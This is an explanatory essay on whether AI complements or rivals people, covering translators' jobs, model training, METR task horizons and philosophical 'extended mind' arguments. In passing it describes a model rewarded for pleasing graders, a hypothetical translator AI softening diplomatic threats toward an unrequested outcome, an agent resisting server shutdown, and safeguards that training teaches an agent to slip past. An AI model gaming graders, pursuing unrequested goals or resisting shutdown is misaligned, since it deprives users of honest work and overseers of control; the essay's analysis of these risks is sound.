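# Complement or Rival: Humans and Advanced AI in Work and Purpose

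## What it means for AI to complement, replace, extend or rival people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people use their minds for, such as translating a letter, writing a program or reading an X-ray. The leading systems of the 2020s are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write, and do work on a computer. Companies sell them both as help for workers and as a way to get work done with fewer workers. A central dispute about AI in economics, philosophy and AI safety research is whether it will mainly add to what people do or take their place.

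People who debate whether AI will complement or rival humans often misunderstand one another, because both words have several meanings. Someone who says that AI complements people may be making an economic claim, that AI raises the value of human work; a claim about teams, that a person and an AI together do better than either alone; a strategic claim, that AI has no goals that conflict with ours; or a claim about purpose, that people will still have something worth doing. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

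### Four questions about one occupation

Capable software came to translation earlier than to most professions. Google launched Google Translate in 2006, and a newer method, neural machine translation, markedly improved the output around 2016, according to Michigan Public (2024).

In the economic sense, AI is a complement to translators if more AI raises what an extra hour of their work produces. It is a substitute if it can do their job, so that buyers need fewer of their hours. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary office that produces reports from software and analysts' hours:

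Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the number of reports, A is the power of the software, H is the analysts' hours, and α is the weight of the software. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and 10 units of each input, the office produces 10 reports. Suppose an AI upgrade doubles the power of the software. If neither input can easily replace the other (ρ = −1), output rises to 13.3 reports. If the software can easily do the analysts' part (ρ = 0.8), output rises to 14.8.

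That gap is wider when measured in the hours the office now needs for its original 10 reports. By the same formula, it needs about 6.7 hours when ρ is −1 and about 1.8 when ρ is 0.8. An extra analyst hour becomes more productive either way, by about 78 percent in the first case and 8 percent in the second, so "complement" and "substitute" are better read as ends of a scale. What happens to the analysts then depends on demand. If cheaper reports bring in enough new orders, the office may keep everyone busy, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox after a 19th-century observation about fuel. How far automation can go before wages fall is also disputed.

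Steele and Cruz put live translation software at public events near the substitute end, and the evidence on translators' employment mostly fits. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local US labour markets after Google released its translation app and found that translator employment declined where people used the app more. Frey estimates that without machine translation the country would have had about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. Those jobs were never created, and ITI (2026), a British translators' institute, reports that Frey does not see "mass displacement" in the figure.

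Whether a person and an AI complement each other as a team depends on their performance. Many translators now correct machine output by comparing it with the original line by line. The translator and the software show team complementarity if the corrected text is better than both the raw machine text and what the translator would have written unaided. Her pay may not reflect this. She could catch a serious error in every contract and still lose income because most clients settle for the unchecked version. One translator of legal and academic texts reported that rates per word had fallen by about half, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. Conversely, a translator might be paid well even if the software would do better without her corrections, because a court still requires a sworn translator's signature.

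Pay and performance reveal little about an AI system's goals. A system is misaligned if it steers towards outcomes that its developers or users do not want, and it has an autonomous goal if it steers towards an outcome that no person asked for. Translation software could replace all human translators and still only translate texts faithfully. Similarly, AI could take over all human work and fully share our goals. Conversely, software could double translators' earnings while softening the threats in diplomatic notes to bring about a result that neither government requested. That software would be a rival in the strategic sense, even though translators would have good reason to be pleased with it.

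AI can affect people's sense of purpose even when it leaves their jobs and pay unchanged. *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* drew on interviews with 41 translators and 268 survey responses, and found that relying too heavily on generative AI had a negative effect, especially in tasks that call for expertise. A survey cannot show that the software caused the harm, but the result makes sense, since a translator may keep her job and salary and still find that little of the work feels like hers. A retired colleague who spends a year translating a single poem, unpaid, may have plenty worth doing but may not be needed, in the sense that others depend on his work and it would not go as well without him. Philosophers disagree about whether purpose requires being needed.

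### How a model learns, and what makes it an agent

The strategic question depends partly on how developers make these systems. They begin by training a language model to predict text that people wrote. The model sees the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Suppose a person wrote "The French word for dog is chien", and the model, given everything before "chien", assigns that word a probability of 20 percent. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, very slightly so that "chien" would score higher next time. Over an enormous number of such corrections, each toward what a person actually wrote, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of translation, since all of these help with prediction.

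Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and uses a different standard, the outcome of the model's own attempts at a task. A grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds that scored well more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. The model can be rewarded for an answer that nobody has written before.

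The way AI models are trained gives some support to both sides of the larger dispute. Learning to predict human writing ties a model closely to that writing, which supports the view that AI extends human intelligence rather than being a separate, competing intelligence. Reinforcement learning loosens that tie, because it trains the model toward a score that is only a stand-in for what people want. If graders prefer smooth prose, a translation model may learn to remove an ambiguity that a lawyer put into a contract on purpose. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user meant. This is one commentator's impression and weak evidence of how common the fault is.

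An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards an outcome, with little or no human direction between steps. A model on its own only turns text into more text, so developers build an agent by connecting a model to a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it tools and runs a loop. The model reads the task and proposes an action, such as opening a file. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of time. An agent told to put a company's website into Portuguese could fetch the pages, settle on consistent terms, translate, test the links and publish. If it makes a mistake, it may publish the whole site before anyone checks the work. An agent need not have an autonomous goal, since the user may have chosen the outcome entirely.

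### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which its chance of success is 50 percent. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed.

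AI models can finish increasingly long tasks, measured by the time a person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts that length at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. For the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the length is now about a working week, and it doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes its figures from The Information. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

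The working week is a rough figure. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier set of tasks. The new set includes much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that the human times for it are mostly estimates. Even the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The growth rate seems more reliable than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times behind METR's earlier results changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

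The horizon also overstates the length of job that an employer can hand over. It requires success only half the time, a low standard for most work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score the answers. The people METR times are new to each task, as new hires would be, so an experienced employee may need far less time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more modest results from inside the company, where agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* requires 80 percent success and estimates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. By his calculation, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Employees' familiarity with the work may explain perhaps a tenfold difference, and the rest depends partly on his own extrapolation and adjustments,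 but it is hard to dispute that the horizons inside the companies are shorter.

AI models are weak at tasks that require judgment. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at judgment too. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year before. METR's time horizons are only an indirect guide for translators, since its tasks come mainly from computing. METR has seen similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels.

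### Competitor, collaborator or tool

Public debate tends to merge the four questions into a single picture of what AI is. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, distinguishes three such pictures: AI as a competitor that displaces people or takes power from them, as a collaborator that works beside them, or as a tool that serves purposes only people can have. She associates the historian Yuval Noah Harari with the competitor view for his claim that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", and defends the tool view against him. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself, which machines cannot do. She rejects the collaborator view for a similar reason, because collaboration requires partners capable of comparable intentions or moral responsibility.

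Much of this argument depends on a demanding sense of "agent". The systems METR tests are agents in a less demanding sense, whether or not they can reflect on themselves, and one that steered towards a harmful outcome would do the same damage under either definition. Margaryan's stronger point is about how people ought to build and use AI, and one can share that aim but doubt that every present system fits the description. AI that is only a tool could still harm workers. The power loom had no goals, but Steele and Cruz recall that less-skilled workers replaced artisan weavers at half the pay.

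Evidence can help resolve only some of these disagreements. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On human extinction and on jobs, the guests differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims. On AI and human relationships, values and definitions played a distinctly larger part. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, but the question of purpose probably resembles the dispute over relationships, and better employment figures alone will not settle it.

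The main positions answer different questions, and a person can consistently hold several of them.

| Position | What it claims | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension view | AI carries human intelligence further and is not a separate, competing intelligence | Strategic, purpose |
| Tool view | Only people have purposes, and AI should stay under their control | Strategic |
| Autonomous-goals objection | Capable AI systems may steer towards outcomes that nobody asked for and that conflict with ours | Strategic |
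| Economic complementarity | More AI makes human work more valuable, so people keep well-paid work | Economic |
| Displacement | AI will do most paid work more cheaply than people can, and wages or jobs will fall | Economic |
| Lasting teams | A person with an AI will go on doing better than the AI alone | Team |
| Purpose from being needed | People need others to depend on them, so AI could harm them even if it made them rich | Purpose |

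## The argument that AI extends human thought through language

The main argument for the extension view is based on language. People put their thoughts into speech, and later into writing, long before computers existed, and language models learn from what people wrote. If the models' abilities come from that writing, AI is the latest way for human thought to work outside the head, and it is no more a rival to people than a library is.

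### Sokolowski on writing and artificial light

The philosopher Robert Sokolowski made this argument in an essay for *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He began with the two senses of the word "artificial". Artificial flowers are paper that only looks like flowers, but artificial light is real light and illuminates a room. Critics of AI think its intelligence is like the paper flower, and supporters think it is like the lamp. The word "synthetic" is similarly ambiguous. According to *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi holds that language models are synthetic because they perform operations of synthesis, not because their language is fake.

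Sokolowski did not think that clever behaviour could settle whether a machine thinks. We see only part of what a machine does, and that part might resemble thinking even if the whole does not, just as paper flowers can look real from one angle. He wanted an account of thinking itself, and he looked for it in writing, which he saw as a bridge between the brain and the computer.

"In a way, we are already replaced by the written word," Sokolowski wrote, and he thought this should make people less afraid of thinking machines. A neon sign that reads "Hotel" does some of the work of a person standing in the street, since travellers read it and go in to ask for a room. Written instructions also take effect when their author is absent, which carries the author's thinking further. When archaeologists find records in a ruined city, the writing has let its inhabitants "speak" to us rather than silencing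 them. Writing also made new activities possible, including history and religions based on a book.

In his account, AI extends written thought because a computer can rearrange statements by rule and derive new ones, while a sign can only state something. This is possible because people can attend to either a word's meaning or its form, a difference he explained by comparing two translators. An interpreter at a conference on shipping thinks about ships and cargoes, and may even finish a sentence before the speaker does. A beginner in Greek looks at word endings, finds the verb, and only at the end works out what the sentence is about. Anyone who can read can switch between the two. Programmers take the beginner's approach much further when they turn letters into ones and zeros and grammar into operations on them. The output still means something because its readers always keep in mind what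 the words are about.

*Does Writing have a Future?* treats writing as an early form of artificial intelligence and recalls the complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that written words seem to speak as if they understood. Plato's Socrates adds that written words only repeat themselves when questioned. This is a weakness in the comparison between writing and AI, because a language model answers questions and an agent can act on the answers.

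Sokolowski asked whether AI would be a postscript to writing, or whether writing would turn out to be a four-thousand-year prelude to AI. He called the expert systems of his day, programs that applied rules typed in by specialists, the "horseless carriages" of the field, and expected his contemporaries to find AI's mature forms hard to imagine.

His reassurance about replacement is also more limited than it seems. Writing amplified the thought of people who wrote, but it probably did less for a messenger who earned his living by carrying news in his head. Artificial light can replace candles because it is real light, whereas paper flowers can't replace real ones in a garden full of bees. In the same way, the more genuine an AI's intelligence is, the better it can substitute for a person's.

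### From perception to language to models

Ken Archer, who leads responsible-AI work at Microsoft, and Harald Wiltsche, a philosopher at Linköping University in Sweden, apply Sokolowski's argument to language models in their paper *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence in Natural Intelligence*. They summarised the paper in Microsoft Research's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* (2026). They build on the work of Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience and its structure, in the early 20th century.

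Husserl held that we perceive stable things through constant change. When you look at a cup, you see only one side, but you take it to have a back and expect certain shapes and colours if you walk round it. If the far side turns out to have a crack, you correct the expectation and still see the same cup. Hearing a melody works similarly over time. You hear each note together with the notes just past and an anticipation of what comes next. Otherwise you would hear only separate sounds.

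In *AI is not artificial*, Wiltsche and Archer argue that language expresses a structure we find in perception and does not create it. They describe someone walking round a car. She sees shades of red and changing contours, all belonging to one car, without explicitly thinking about them. Then she notices a scratch and stops. She now grasps the car as a thing with properties: it is red, smooth and damaged. Only at this point does she have something to put into a sentence, and the sentence has the same form as what she grasped, a subject and something true of it.

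People then pass the results on, and later generations use them without repeating the work. Husserl called this "sedimentation". A schoolchild, for example, can use Pythagoras's theorem without proving it. Language contains many such results, and a model trained on text learns how they relate to one another. It can continue "the cup fell off the table and" with "broke" because people who had dropped cups wrote about it. Durt, Froese and Fuchs had earlier argued similarly that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, so a model of those patterns can produce human-like text without having human mental capacities.

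Archer and Wiltsche conclude that AI presupposes human intelligence. They regard AI as real intelligence, but derived from ours, and they think this explains what it does badly. A person who expects milk in the fridge can open the door and find out. A model that is only continuing a text about the fridge cannot check, so it may mention milk that is not there. This is how they explain hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods. They give a similar explanation of the "compositionality gap", where models handle familiar patterns of reasoning but fail when they have to combine concepts in a new way. A model might correctly describe how a knight moves in chess and what a doughnut-shaped surface is, yet lose track of a knight on a doughnut-shaped board. They think systems that also process images have the same problem, because these systems learn which visual patterns go with which words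 and do not perceive lasting objects.

Archer and Wiltsche call this a structural boundary that engineering alone will not remove. Test results can count against this bold prediction. It is most plausible for a model that only reads. An agent that writes a program and runs it gets an error message if the program is wrong, and developers also use such results in reinforcement learning. Archer and Wiltsche could answer that a person wrote the test and decided what counts as passing. That is often true, but whether the program crashes or runs doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it, so the agent's work is checked against something outside text. It is an empirical question how much such narrow contact can make up for the absence of a body and a life.

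Critics have attacked the middle step, from language to models, for opposite reasons. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) reject the assumption that a natural language is a distinct and complete thing whose essential features a model could capture, and the matching assumption that the data are complete. If they are right, text preserves only part of what people do when they talk, and a model extends only that part. This would weaken the claim that AI extends human understanding but support the claim that AI depends on people for what it lacks.

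In IAI's *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, Elan Barenholtz argues that grounding in external reality cannot be a basic requirement for language, because language models learn to talk without any direct exposure to the world. But the models learned from sentences written by people who did have that exposure. Someone can learn the geography of Peru from an atlas without going there, but that does not show that the atlas could have existed if nobody had gone. Barenholtz's observation is stronger evidence against a different claim, that a system without contact with the world must use language badly, so Archer and Wiltsche need to be careful not to rely on that claim.

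Matteo Pasquinelli argues that AI systems automate social relations that have built up in human cooperation, the division of labour and culture at large. His account also traces AI to people, but it makes rivalry easier to see. If a model has learned how an office divides and coordinates its work, the first people it can replace may be the people it learned from.

### System safety and the "rogue" AI

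Archer and Wiltsche conclude that the most immediate dangers of AI come from its ability to extend patterns of reasoning without any responsibility to the world, not from human-like intentions. A system may produce persuasive claims with no basis, repeat a flawed decision thousands of times, or do harm because somebody connected it to the wrong controls. Talk of a "rogue superintelligence" draws attention to the machine's supposed intentions and away from the people who built and connected it.

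They therefore favour system safety, which relies on the checks, limits and responsible people around a model rather than on the model's own dispositions. The industry calls such layers of safeguards a harness. For an agent that translates a company's website, the harness might give it access only to a draft copy, test every link, record each change and require an editor's approval before publication. Archer and Wiltsche think these layers will always be needed, because a model cannot take responsibility and so its builders cannot transfer or share theirs.

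The advice is good and does not depend on Husserl. A dog's owner is responsible for its bites even though the dog has wants of its own. Likewise, one can hold developers fully responsible for AI systems and still think some of those systems may come to steer towards outcomes nobody asked for.

The strength a harness needs also depends on the model inside it. Suppose an agent has three safeguards, each of which misses one harmful action in ten. If they fail independently, one harmful action in a thousand gets through, but if all three miss the same kind of action, one in ten does. The rate could be higher still if training has rewarded the agent for work that passes the checks, because its harmful actions may then be concentrated among those the checks miss. An engineer has to study the model's dispositions to know which case applies, so system safety requires model safety.

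Archer and Wiltsche go further and call the view of AI as a rival the central societal risk of AI. They argue that people who mistake AI for a rival intelligence disregard the human experience it came from, which diminishes both their own humanity and the promise of AI. In their view, such people are also likely to trust AI systems too much because they mistake them for autonomous minds. Too much trust is a danger, but the extension view can also encourage it. Someone who thinks of a chatbot's answer as an extension of her own thinking may check it less than she would check a stranger's.

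To show that this risk is the central one, they would have to compare it with lost livelihoods, deliberate misuse and misaligned systems, which they don't do in their summary. If we treat AI as a possible rival when it is only an extension of people, we waste effort on precautions and perhaps lose some self-respect, but treating it as an extension when it can work against us could leave us without precautions we needed. Archer's employer sells AI systems, which is a reason to read the argument closely, although a company looking for an excuse would be unlikely to choose a theory that puts all the responsibility on builders.

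The economist Glen Weyl, also at Microsoft, similarly argued in a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that engineers build worse AI when they picture superintelligence as a separate machine that processes information autonomously. He said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective systems. He may well be right about the effect on design, but his model for superintelligence was the Gaia hypothesis, in which all living things and their environment form one self-regulating system that people are part of but do not control.

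### Lerchner's argument that computation needs an interpreter

Archer and Wiltsche count Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as an ally. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), his paper, argues that computation cannot produce consciousness. Many philosophers and computer scientists believe that a system with the right pattern of computation would have experiences, whatever it was made of. Lerchner argues that computation itself presupposes a conscious "mapmaker". A chip contains continuously varying voltages, and it computes with ones and zeros only under a description that treats some voltages as 1 and others as 0. Only someone who already has experiences can draw up such a description. On this view, a computer can simulate experience without having any, just as it can simulate a storm without producing rain.

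On this account, even the machine's symbols depend on people, which supports the extension view. Sokolowski had said similarly that a word is a word only for someone who can attend to both the sign and its meaning.

One reply is that computation doesn't need a mapmaker. According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas believes that brains evolved to compute and are literally computers. He says that most of what they compute is predictions, as in AI. If he is right, computation existed in nature before anyone could describe it. He too concludes that AI may not be artificial, but he starts from a premise that Lerchner rejects. His version is also much less comforting to anyone who wants a permanent difference between people and machines.

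A more modest reply is that engineers choose which voltages count as 1, but the finished chip behaves the same way whether or not anyone is interpreting it. The computer in a driverless car would still apply the brakes if everyone who understood its code had died. Lerchner can accept this and still deny that the car feels anything.

For the same reason, his argument cannot show that AI is no rival. Although a simulated storm gets nothing wet, a program that simulates playing chess wins real games, and one that simulates translating produces a translation that a client can use. For most paid work, simulating the task is as good as doing it. Masi (2024) argues that a machine without conscious experience may fall short of general intelligence even if it has a body. This argument needs the further premise that some tasks require conscious experience, which we can test by seeing which tasks machines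 keep failing at. Consciousness matters a great deal to what we might owe an AI system, but a system without it could still take someone's job or disable a power grid.

### Whether something that comes from human thought can be a rival

Archer states the central inference most plainly on his Microsoft profile page: "Because AI presupposes human intelligence, it's not beyond our understanding or control." The premise may be entirely true, but the conclusion does not follow. Children get their language and much of their knowledge from their parents, and can still grow up to defy them. Former employees can use what a company taught them to start a competitor. Financial markets consist entirely of human decisions, and can still crash against the wishes of everyone in them.

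In the economic sense, the fact that AI learned from human language is more a reason to expect it to be a rival than a complement. Translation software can compete with translators because it learned from their translations. If it had learned nothing from human work, clients would have no use for it.

A human origin is not much of a guarantee in the strategic sense either. Human writing shows patience and fairness, but it also describes frauds and coups and includes instructions for deceiving auditors. A model that extends the patterns in this writing can extend those too. Developers try to train such behaviour out, but we can't tell from the text's human origin whether the training succeeds.

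Defenders of the extension view could reply that by "rival" they mean a second source of meaning alongside the human one, as an alien mind would be, and that AI is not a rival in this sense. This is plausible for what a model learns by predicting text. But it is a claim about where AI comes from, and it could be true even if AI caused mass unemployment and resisted correction.

Aristotle suggests another route to the same conclusion. He held that natural things have a source of change within themselves, as an acorn grows into an oak, while a bed, as a bed, has no such source. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) applies this to AI, whose ends come from design, training and deployment rather than from any nature of its own. An AI system can still have purposes that compete with ours, because training can impose an end that the developers did not intend, and the system will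 steer towards it. The paper treats instrumental goals, which are steps towards other goals, as structural features of AI that people must manage and cannot expect to eliminate. An agent assigned only to keep a website running could work against anyone who tries to switch off the server, and some researchers regard [autonomous goals of this kind](#) as the main danger of AI.

Jaeger (2023) argues that systems built from algorithms are not at all likely to have true agency. He reasons that living things face mostly ill-defined problems, whereas an algorithm exists in a "small world" where every problem is well-defined. He concludes that discussion should focus on today's narrow tools. But he, like Margaryan, sets a demanding standard for agency, and a system can do damage without meeting it.

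The argument from language also does not cover AI that learned without language. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It was given the rules but no human games to study, so hardly any of its skill came from human play. A defender of the extension view can still say that AlphaZero served a human purpose, because people supplied the rules and decided that winning was the aim. But that defence relies on people being the ones who want something, rather than on AI being made from human thought.

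### Quotation, distinctions and desire

Sokolowski saw that this might decide the matter. The AI of 1988 was best at inference, or drawing conclusions from given premises. He named three other kinds of thinking and left open whether AI would come to share them.

Sokolowski used "quotation" to mean stating how things look to somebody else, not just repeating their words. It can be layered, as when Mary describes how John sees a quarrel. The speaker keeps her own point of view throughout, which he called being the "citational center". Logic programs of the time reasoned from a single point of view. A current language model can set out how each side in a divorce sees the sale of the house, so it does much of what he said programs would have to learn. It is much less clear whether it also has its own point of view, from which it tells the others apart. If it has none, people quote their machines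 but are never quoted by them in this sense, which he thought might happen.

People have to distinguish two things before they can reason about them. Sokolowski's example was a person who realises that a difficult situation is both threatening and insidiously attractive. He asked whether a distinction could "dawn" on a machine, or whether machines were like household pets that eat only what people choose to give them. Programmers had to enter an expert system's categories one by one. Models now find categories in data without being given a list, so part of his doubt is out of date. But the distinctions they find in text are mostly ones that people had already drawn. The hard test is whether AI can draw a useful distinction that nobody has made before, and Archer and Wiltsche predict that it will fail.

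Sokolowski began his discussion of desire with David Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions, meaning that our desires set the ends and reason finds the means. He conceded that if Hume was right, AI "may go far in replacing" natural intelligence, since computers are good at finding means to a given end. But he thought Hume had missed that thinking changes what people want. We want dinner and not just nourishment, a home and not just shelter, and only a being that thinks can want justice or forgiveness. The computers he knew needed people to set their goals in advance. He wondered whether a machine's reasoning could ever become a thoughtful desire, and asked, "Or will all the wanting be always our own?"

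Sokolowski wrote that if AI could do all three, it would look much more like a genuine replacement for natural intelligence. If it could not, it could still complement them, and we would learn what they are from the contrast. He was more cautious than the people who now build on his essay, since we cannot tell from his account of writing whether AI will be able to do all three.

The answer to his last question also depends on what wanting means. For a person, wanting usually involves feeling something, and if Lerchner's argument works, no program will ever want anything in that sense. But wanting also shows in behaviour, when someone keeps working towards an outcome and finds ways round obstacles, and a machine could do that without feeling anything. Only the behaviour matters for the strategic question, since machines could steer towards outcomes we don't want even if only people felt any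 desire. The feeling matters more for the question of purpose. If only people can care how things turn out, they will still have a reason to decide what is worth doing, even if machines do most of it.

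## The argument that AI becomes part of the human mind

Unlike the argument from language, which is about where AI comes from, another argument for the extension view is about how people use it. If someone relies on a tool closely enough, the argument goes, it becomes part of her mind, and she can no more compete with it than with her own memory. This could hold even for a machine developed without any human writing.

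### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) began with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often do so to find out whether the shape fits at all. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. Their rule, which philosophers now call the parity principle, is that a part of the world is part of our thinking if it does something we would call thinking had it happened in the head.

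Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed it before he opened his notebook. They reject the alternative, that he believed only that the notebook held the address, because it would add a step about the notebook to every explanation of what he does, and nobody adds such a step about Inga's memory. A "Twin Otto" with an identical brain, who had written down 51st Street by mistake, would walk to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs, and the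 difference is in their notebooks.

A footnote to the paper lists its authors in order of how strongly they believed its thesis, with Clark first.

Clark and Chalmers thought that only some of the information a person looks up counts as part of her mind. They named four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can get at its contents easily, he automatically trusts what he reads, and he wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it. They were least sure that past acceptance was necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. They thought the Internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except for someone who relied on it and trusted it to an unusual degree.

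Other people can meet the conditions for being part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers suggested that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and that an accountant or a spouse might hold other beliefs in the same way. This makes the theory less reassuring about rivalry, because an accountant who meets the conditions can still embezzle. The trust condition doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that the client trust the accountant, and embezzlers rely on their clients' trust.

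### A notebook, a chatbot and an agent working overnight

Clark applied the idea to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He holds that it is our basic nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. He may be right about human nature, but tools differ greatly in how well they meet the 1998 conditions for being part of the mind.

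| Condition | Otto's notebook | A chatbot | An agent working overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user consults it whenever it is relevant | Yes | Only heavy users do | No, the user is asleep |
| The user can get at its contents easily | Yes, except in the shower or the dark | Usually, while the service is running | Mostly the results, in the morning |
| The user trusts it automatically | Yes | Some users do | Only if the user skips the review |
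| The user has already accepted its contents | Yes | No, most answers are new | No, the user chose the task but not the steps |

The claim that Otto's notebook holds his beliefs is doubtful only in unusual cases. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe something that another person had secretly written in it, and they left the question open. If belief requires having accepted the information in the past, he would not.

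A chatbot does not hold its user's beliefs the way Otto's notebook holds his, mainly because it composes its answers, whereas the notebook contains what Otto wrote in it. If being able to get an answer on request were enough for belief, a user would already believe whatever the chatbot would tell her about battles she has never heard of. If it gave contradictory answers when she reworded a question, she would believe both. A chatbot's saved record of her own decisions is much closer to the notebook.

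Under the theory, a chatbot counts more as part of a user's mind if she believes whatever it tells her than if she checks its answers, because checking means she does not trust them automatically. The theory was never meant as advice, but this is an awkward result for people who hope that AI will become part of us, since it would be less a part of careful users.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the usual conditions assume a passive tool. In one of their examples, a speaker is looking for a word to describe a philosopher's writing, and when a colleague offers "abstruse", he accepts it as the word he wanted. AI can now make such suggestions while someone writes or draws. They compare this kind of AI to clay that shapes itself by anticipating the potter's hands. Such a tool can feel like part of the user even while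 it steers her, as in their example of a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements faster than she can fully notice. They consider using such a tool closer to dealing with another person than to using a notebook, but still count the AI's contributions as part of the user's own creative process. That seems right for a suggested word, which the writer can compare with what she meant to say, but less convincing for a whole report.

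AI agents are the hardest case for the extended mind theory. Suppose a manager asks an agent at six in the evening to tidy up a customer database, and by morning it has merged duplicate records, deleted 400 others and emailed some of the customers. The manager's being asleep is not a problem in itself, since Inga, Clark and Chalmers's example of a person using ordinary memory, keeps her beliefs when she sleeps. But Inga's memory does not take actions overnight, as the agent did. The agent also worked for hours without the two-way interaction between person and tool on which Clark and Chalmers based their argument.

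Clark later wrote that thinking can extend beyond the organism, but that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" (quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*). For most of that night, the agent was the most active element. The same article challenges Clark's principle and proposes "human-extended machine cognition", in which the person extends the machine's thinking instead of the machine extending the person's. A defender could reply that the manager set the task and will judge the result. That makes her responsible for the agent's work, but it does not make the agent's thinking part of her mind, just as an employee's thinking is not part of a manager's mind.

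Clark himself does not assume that AI will always be an extension of people. In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, Clark (2024) pointed out that text-predicting systems have only a "verbal fossil trail" of human action and cannot run their own experiments. Agents that write and run programs have since partly overcome this limit. He also asked whether AI might one day protect its own hardware and secure its own power. He saw nothing pushing the systems of the time in that direction, but did not think it "obviously off-limits".

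### Noller on where AI gets its purposes

In *Extended human agency*, the philosopher Jörg Noller (2024) moves the argument from thinking to acting. He defines intelligence broadly as the capacity to realise purposes. Intelligence is "autonomous" if it pursues its own purposes and "heteronomous" if its purposes come from outside. Noller holds that AI is always heteronomous. When someone uses software to translate a letter, the purpose is hers, and the software extends it. The training data carry human purposes too, because people wrote the texts for reasons.

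Noller therefore rejects both the view that AI is just a tool and the view that it resembles a person. He asks us to picture AI "horizontally", as part of everyday life, rather than "vertically", as a power above us. He accepts that improper use could restrict what people can do instead of extending it.

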